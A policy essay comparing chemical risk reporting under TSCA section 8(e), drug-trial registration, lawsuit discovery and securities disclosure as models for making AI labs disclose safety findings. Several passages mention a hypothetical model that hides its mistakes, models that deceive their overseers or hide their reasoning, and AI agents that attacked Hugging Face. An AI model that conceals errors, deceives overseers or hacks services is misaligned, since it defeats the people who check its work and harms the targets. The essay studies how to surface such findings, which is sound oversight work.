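Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to companies that make, process or distribute chemicals in the United States. If a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows the agency already has the information. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former EPA officials, traces the rule to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

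"Immediately" originally meant within 15 working days. Guidance in EPA (2003) extended this to 30 calendar days. The period begins when any employee who can appreciate the information's significance obtains it, so a company can't delay the deadline by keeping a result from head office. In an emergency, such as a dangerous spill, the company should telephone as soon as it knows.

To decide whether a risk is substantial, the company considers how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For cancer and birth defects, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence that people are exposed to it. The company is not allowed to weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the danger or to wait for conclusive proof. It may have to report even preliminary results from an unfinished study.

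The duty also covers chemicals that nobody sells yet. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) gives the example of serious toxic effects in a substance still in research and development. A company should not discount such a result just because it believes nobody has been exposed. It doesn't have to report findings taken entirely from scientific publications, or results that only confirm a well-established effect, so the rule applies mainly to research the public has not seen.

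Much of this research becomes public. The EPA can generally release health and safety information even if the company marks it confidential, but must protect details of how the company makes the chemical. A company that wants to keep passages secret sends a second copy with them blanked out, and the agency puts that copy in a public file.

By 2016 the EPA had received more than 20,000 notices. Some of the most useful came in the late 1990s and concerned PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents. Auer and colleagues describe how new studies had found unusual and serious effects in animals and had detected PFOS in people and wildlife around the world. The American manufacturer agreed to stop making it, and the EPA then restricted about 270 related chemicals.

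The EPA often did little with what it learned. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that in almost 18 years the agency had used the Act to regulate only nine chemicals. To restrict a chemical already on the market, the agency had to show that the risk outweighed the cost to industry and the benefits of the product. Congress relaxed this standard in 2016, four decades after creating the duty to report.

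### The results DuPont did not report

In 1981 DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers at a West Virginia plant that handled PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon products. At least one woman had passed PFOA to her foetus, according to EPA (2004). The agency had animal data showing that this could happen, but no human data. DuPont did not report the result.

The company also found PFOA in local drinking water in the 1980s. By 1987 it understood that the level in nearby homes exceeded its own community guideline of one part per billion. In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for known toxicological information about PFOA under a waste permit, and the company left the 1981 blood results out of its reply.

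The EPA learned of those results in March 2001, almost 20 years after DuPont obtained them, despite two separate legal duties to disclose them. Robert Bilott, a lawyer, had found them among documents from a class action over contaminated water and sent the agency copies.

EPA (2005) announced a settlement that December in which DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight alleged violations fell under section 8(e).

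The penalty was a record, but small compared with the legal maximum. Granta Nakayama, who ran the EPA's enforcement office, calculated in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (2005) that daily fines for withholding the 1981 results alone could in theory reach $183.8 million. Nakayama also explained why the agency might get less. DuPont planned to argue that the results merely confirmed the animal data. If a judge agreed that withholding them had not directly disrupted the agency's work, the maximum would fall to about $6.1 million. A five-year time limit on penalties could also have reduced the $183.8 million to $16.6 million, or ruled out any penalty for the 1981 results.

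More unreported research came to light during the negotiations. DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents. The agency already had most of them, but it decided that three rat studies from 1997 should have been reported at the time. After the settlement, DuPont paid another $3.3 million over failures to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### An amnesty for old studies

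By 1991 the EPA had noticed that some companies were explaining away alarming results. If a study found tumours in rats, for example, a company might weigh it against other evidence and decide there was no substantial risk. The EPA said that it was the agency's job to weigh the evidence, and that companies should report serious effects without doing so first.

Companies also complained, reasonably, that the penalties meant to make them report studies were discouraging them from looking for old ones. A firm that searched its files and found an unreported study from 1982 would be giving the government proof of a nine-year violation, punishable by up to $25,000 a day.

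The EPA responded with a one-time audit programme with fixed penalties. Companies that joined agreed to search their files and pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. In return, the EPA would not seek further penalties for reporting those studies late. At $6,000 each, a company reached the limit with its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that, so a company with a large backlog had good reason to submit everything.

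Companies submitted thousands of studies. Most companies could presumably have sent them years earlier, so the response is strong evidence that the ordinary reporting duty had failed to bring out many studies. It is weaker evidence that companies had now submitted everything reportable, because each company decided for itself which studies to send. However, the EPA kept the right to seek full penalties if it later discovered a reportable study that a company had left out.

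The programme also unintentionally complicated a later EPA case against DuPont. The EPA had planned a second phase on chemical contamination of the environment and suspended parts of its guidance while it rewrote them, but it cancelled the phase in 1996. DuPont later claimed that the agency had waived enforcement for this kind of information. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the paperwork, and the EPA limited its penalty claim over the drinking water data to the years 1992 to 1996.

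### What labs could report under a similar rule

Stix and colleagues count new chemicals among the products most similar to advanced AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. The most useful part of section 8(e) for AI is that a finding is enough to trigger the duty to report, while most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident apply only if someone has been hurt.

In the hypothetical case of the model that hides its mistakes, a rule like section 8(e) would give the lab 30 days from the first credible result to report it, even if the lab had not finished a paper or released the model. The division between public and confidential information would also work well, because the lab could publish the behaviour and keep the training method secret, like a manufacturing process.

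A new law could also borrow the idea of a one-time search, because a law that applied only to future results would miss years of research. Labs would not need an amnesty at first, since they broke no disclosure rule by keeping old findings to themselves. Anthropic's searches of its old test transcripts in 2026 showed that a lab can search a very large archive when it has a reason to.

The definition of a reportable finding would be much harder to adapt. Toxicologists have standard tests and largely agree on what a tumour or a birth defect is. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how much deception in a test is serious, and they often try to provoke it. A regulator would have to publish and frequently update a list of effects that labs must always report, such as a model concealing errors during ordinary work. The time limit might also need to be shorter, because a lab may replace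 a model before a 30-day deadline has passed.

Like incident reporting, a duty to report findings gives labs a reason not to look. If a lab runs a test and withholds the result, the regulator, like the EPA before Bilott's letter, can't tell that anything is missing because it didn't know to expect a result.

### Registering drug trials in advance

Medicine has a partial solution. Before a trial's results are known, the company or university running it registers the trial in a public database, listing the treatment, the number of patients, the main outcome it will measure and the expected finish date. If no results have appeared well after that date, anyone can see that they are missing. Readers can also check whether the researchers later switched to a main outcome that made the treatment look better.

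In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing studies in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children and had raised concerns about suicidal behaviour. The company denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. Around the same time, leading medical journals announced that they would not publish trials that had not been registered at the start. Since 2007, US law has required most drug trials beyond the earliest stage to be registered within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Results are generally due within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome.

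In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a former reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and four colleagues used the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants to show how much had been missing from the published record. Companies had to tell the FDA in advance about trials they would use to seek approval, so the agency had the results of all 74 trials, whether or not they were favorable.

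The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only 3 were published in line with the FDA's view. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

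The FDA had the complete record, but the doctors prescribing the drugs did not. California's confidential summaries of risk from internal AI use could likewise inform the state without informing outsiders.

Registration seems to have helped. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcomes publicly, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but it is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose their best-looking outcome after seeing the results. When Turner and colleagues returned to the subject in 2022, they found that companies had accurately published nearly half of the negative trials of newer antidepressants, compared with about one in ten in their earlier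 study.

Many researchers still miss the deadline. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were legally required to report results on the US government's register. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Drug companies did better than universities. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Even so, DeVito and his colleagues could count the missing results and name the organisations responsible, which nobody could have done for DuPont's blood tests.

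### Could labs register training runs?

Large training runs, like drug trials, are expensive, planned weeks or months ahead, and few enough for officials to keep a list. Before starting a run above some threshold of computing power, a lab could record the run's purpose, expected end date and planned safety tests. It would then have to report the results by a fixed date, even if it abandoned the model. Executive Order 14110 briefly required labs to tell the US government about such training plans, but it did not create a public register.

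Officials could also check a register of large runs against other evidence. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, so cloud companies' records and power use might reveal a run the lab had left out. Nothing similar would expose an unregistered experiment on a small model.

Small experiments are also far too numerous to register individually. A researcher with AI agents can start dozens in a day, change the question halfway through and drop most of them by the evening, so the list would be too long for anyone to use. Registration would work better for safety tests on a lab's most capable models, including those it uses only internally. If a lab registered 40 tests and reported 31, an official could ask about the other 9.

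Such a register might have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. Officials could have checked the register for hacking tests under way that week and called the labs running them.

Drug trials are harder to hide than AI research because many people outside the company know about them, including patients, hospital staff and ethics committees. Drug companies also need regulators to approve their products and want journals to publish their results, and both can refuse. An AI lab that doesn't plan to publish a paper or release a product needs no such approval, so registration would have to be a legal duty with real penalties. To protect trade secrets, an entry could stay confidential for a year or so, much as US law lets drug companies delay posting results for products not yet approved.

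Registration would catch the hypothetical finding only if the lab had planned to test for it. If the lab had registered a test of whether its model concealed mistakes, the missing result would stand out. But the register would show only an ordinary training run if a researcher had found the behaviour by accident while fixing something else. A duty to report findings would cover such a discovery, so the two rules would work better together than alone.

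### How lawsuits bring out documents

In an American civil case, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, covers anything relevant to the claims, proportionate to the case and not legally privileged. Lawyers can request emails, reports and data, send written questions, and question employees under oath. A company can ask the judge to limit a request, but the judge can punish it for disobeying an order.

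The public doesn't automatically see the documents a company hands over in a lawsuit. Judges often issue protective orders that let lawyers and experts read trade secrets but not share them. Documents usually become public when a party files them with the court or uses them at trial, though a judge may still seal them. If the parties settle early, most of the material may never become public.

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the major cigarette companies in 1994, and their lawyers demanded internal records on a scale that earlier plaintiffs could not afford. The companies claimed that many of the documents were privileged communications with their lawyers. The courts rejected this claim for about 39,000 documents, partly because of evidence that the companies had used lawyers to hide research. A congressional committee put those documents online in April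 1998.

The companies settled the case the next month, but the terms opened their document collections to the public. That November, a wider settlement with 46 states required the companies to put their documents on websites. Researchers still search the tens of millions of pages that became available.

Some of those pages contained unpublished scientific results. In 2005 Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz analysed experiments Philip Morris had run in the 1980s at a laboratory in Germany. The company's scientists had tested the smoke that drifts from the end of a lit cigarette, which makes up most second-hand smoke. For the same weight of particles, this drifting smoke was about four times as toxic to rats as the smoke a smoker inhales. The public learned this roughly 20 years late, and governments spent much of that time arguing about whether second-hand smoke was dangerous.

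### What AI cases have revealed

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its non-profit mission. That March, OpenAI published old emails in its defence. In one of them, sent in January 2016, about three weeks after the company's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied, "Yup".

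The email shows that OpenAI's leaders expected to withhold research long before they had a product to protect. Other material from the dispute has been more about people than experiments. In a 2025 deposition, for example, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors, in which he accused Sam Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The case was mainly about whether OpenAI had broken promises about its mission and structure, so Musk's lawyers had less reason to ask how it trained its models.

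Copyright cases have revealed more about research, because they depend on what a model was trained on. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had also bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them. Outsiders can learn much less from the short description of training data in a system card. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, avoiding a trial that might have revealed more.

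A similar case against Meta exposed the company's experiments with training data. Business Insider reported in 2025 that, according to court documents, Meta's researchers had added books from a pirate library to a model's training data and found that its scores improved. AI companies rarely publish results on the value of a particular kind of data, and these became public only because authors argued that their books had commercial value to Meta.

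Litigants can also use discovery to get records of how models behave. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for their copyright case. The public can't read them, but outside experts can analyse them for the court. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident could bring out much more, because records of how OpenAI trained and monitored its agents are likely to be relevant. If the state gets those records, a trial may reveal more about an internal model than any report under SB 53.

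The tobacco litigation is a useful precedent for cases like California's, in which a government with money and expertise sues over a serious public danger. Judges could encourage settlements that open a company's records. AI labs may leave better evidence than tobacco companies did, because the labs log what their agents do and often keep the agents' written reasoning.

But only someone with a legal claim can sue, and that usually means someone who has been harmed. The researchers in the hypothetical case have found a problem that hasn't hurt anybody yet, so nobody has grounds to sue. Lawsuits are also slow. A tobacco study could still be useful after 20 years, but a finding about an AI model may be out of date by the time a court hears the case.

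Companies can also adapt to the risk of discovery. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employee chat messages as it should have for an antitrust case. A lab that expects lawsuits may tell researchers to write less down or to involve lawyers early. Discovery would then reveal less, and the lab's own staff could find it harder to trace safety problems.

### What investors have a right to know

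A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement with the SEC. The statement describes the business, its finances and the main risks of investing in it. After the sale, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events, including serious cybersecurity incidents, within days.

Much depends on whether a fact is "material". The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. A later ruling added that, for events that may never happen, courts should weigh both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. A small chance of an AI accident that could destroy the company might therefore be material, even if nobody can estimate the chance well.

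Companies often deal with such risks by warning that something "could" happen, which can be misleading if it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A lab could face a similar claim if it warned investors that its models might one day deceive their overseers when it knew that one already had, in a way that threatened the business.

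Anthropic became subject to these rules in 2026, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In an October securities filing, it disclosed that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they were increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of writing code themselves.

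Outside researchers have been asking for figures like these on internal use. The figures are also more credible than a claim in a blog post, because investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Everyone, including Anthropic's competitors, could read the figures at the same time.

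These figures are still a poor measure of how much AI is speeding up research. An engineer can produce 45 times as much code without making 45 times as much progress, since much of it may be routine, experimental or soon deleted. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The figures also don't measure how carefully people check what Claude writes, which matters more for safety than the amount.

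Outsiders may learn a little more from the SEC's review of registration statements, in which staff can ask a company to explain or support a claim. The staff publish this correspondence, with some redactions, no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. For a company that listed in mid-November, that means mid-December at the earliest. If the staff asked how Anthropic measured Claude's share of the code, outsiders may be able to read the answer.

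### What investors need not be told

Securities law protects people who might lose money on shares, so a danger to the public is relevant under it only if the danger could also affect the company's value. Anthropic had a commercial reason to report that AI writes a high share of its code, because that suggests an efficient business. It has no comparable reason to volunteer how often its internal models hide their reasoning. A company that publishes a flattering figure can usually stop reporting it later, unless the omission makes something else it says misleading.

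A company's silence is often legal. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can't use the main federal rule against securities fraud to sue a company for leaving something out unless the omission made a statement misleading. The rules for registration statements are stricter, but they still don't require a company to publish its experiments, its training methods or the abilities of every unreleased model.

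Google DeepMind's results reach investors through Alphabet, whose search and advertising businesses are so large that a worrying experiment would rarely be material. A private lab that raises money from a few large investors can show them its research under confidentiality agreements without disclosing it to the public.

Anthropic would probably not have to tell its shareholders about a discovery like the one in the hypothetical case, because it could stop using the training method, lose a few weeks of work and keep selling its other models. If the problem forced it to delay a major product, investors would have a much better claim to hear about the delay. Even then, the company might be able to explain the delay as "additional safety testing" without mentioning what the tests found.
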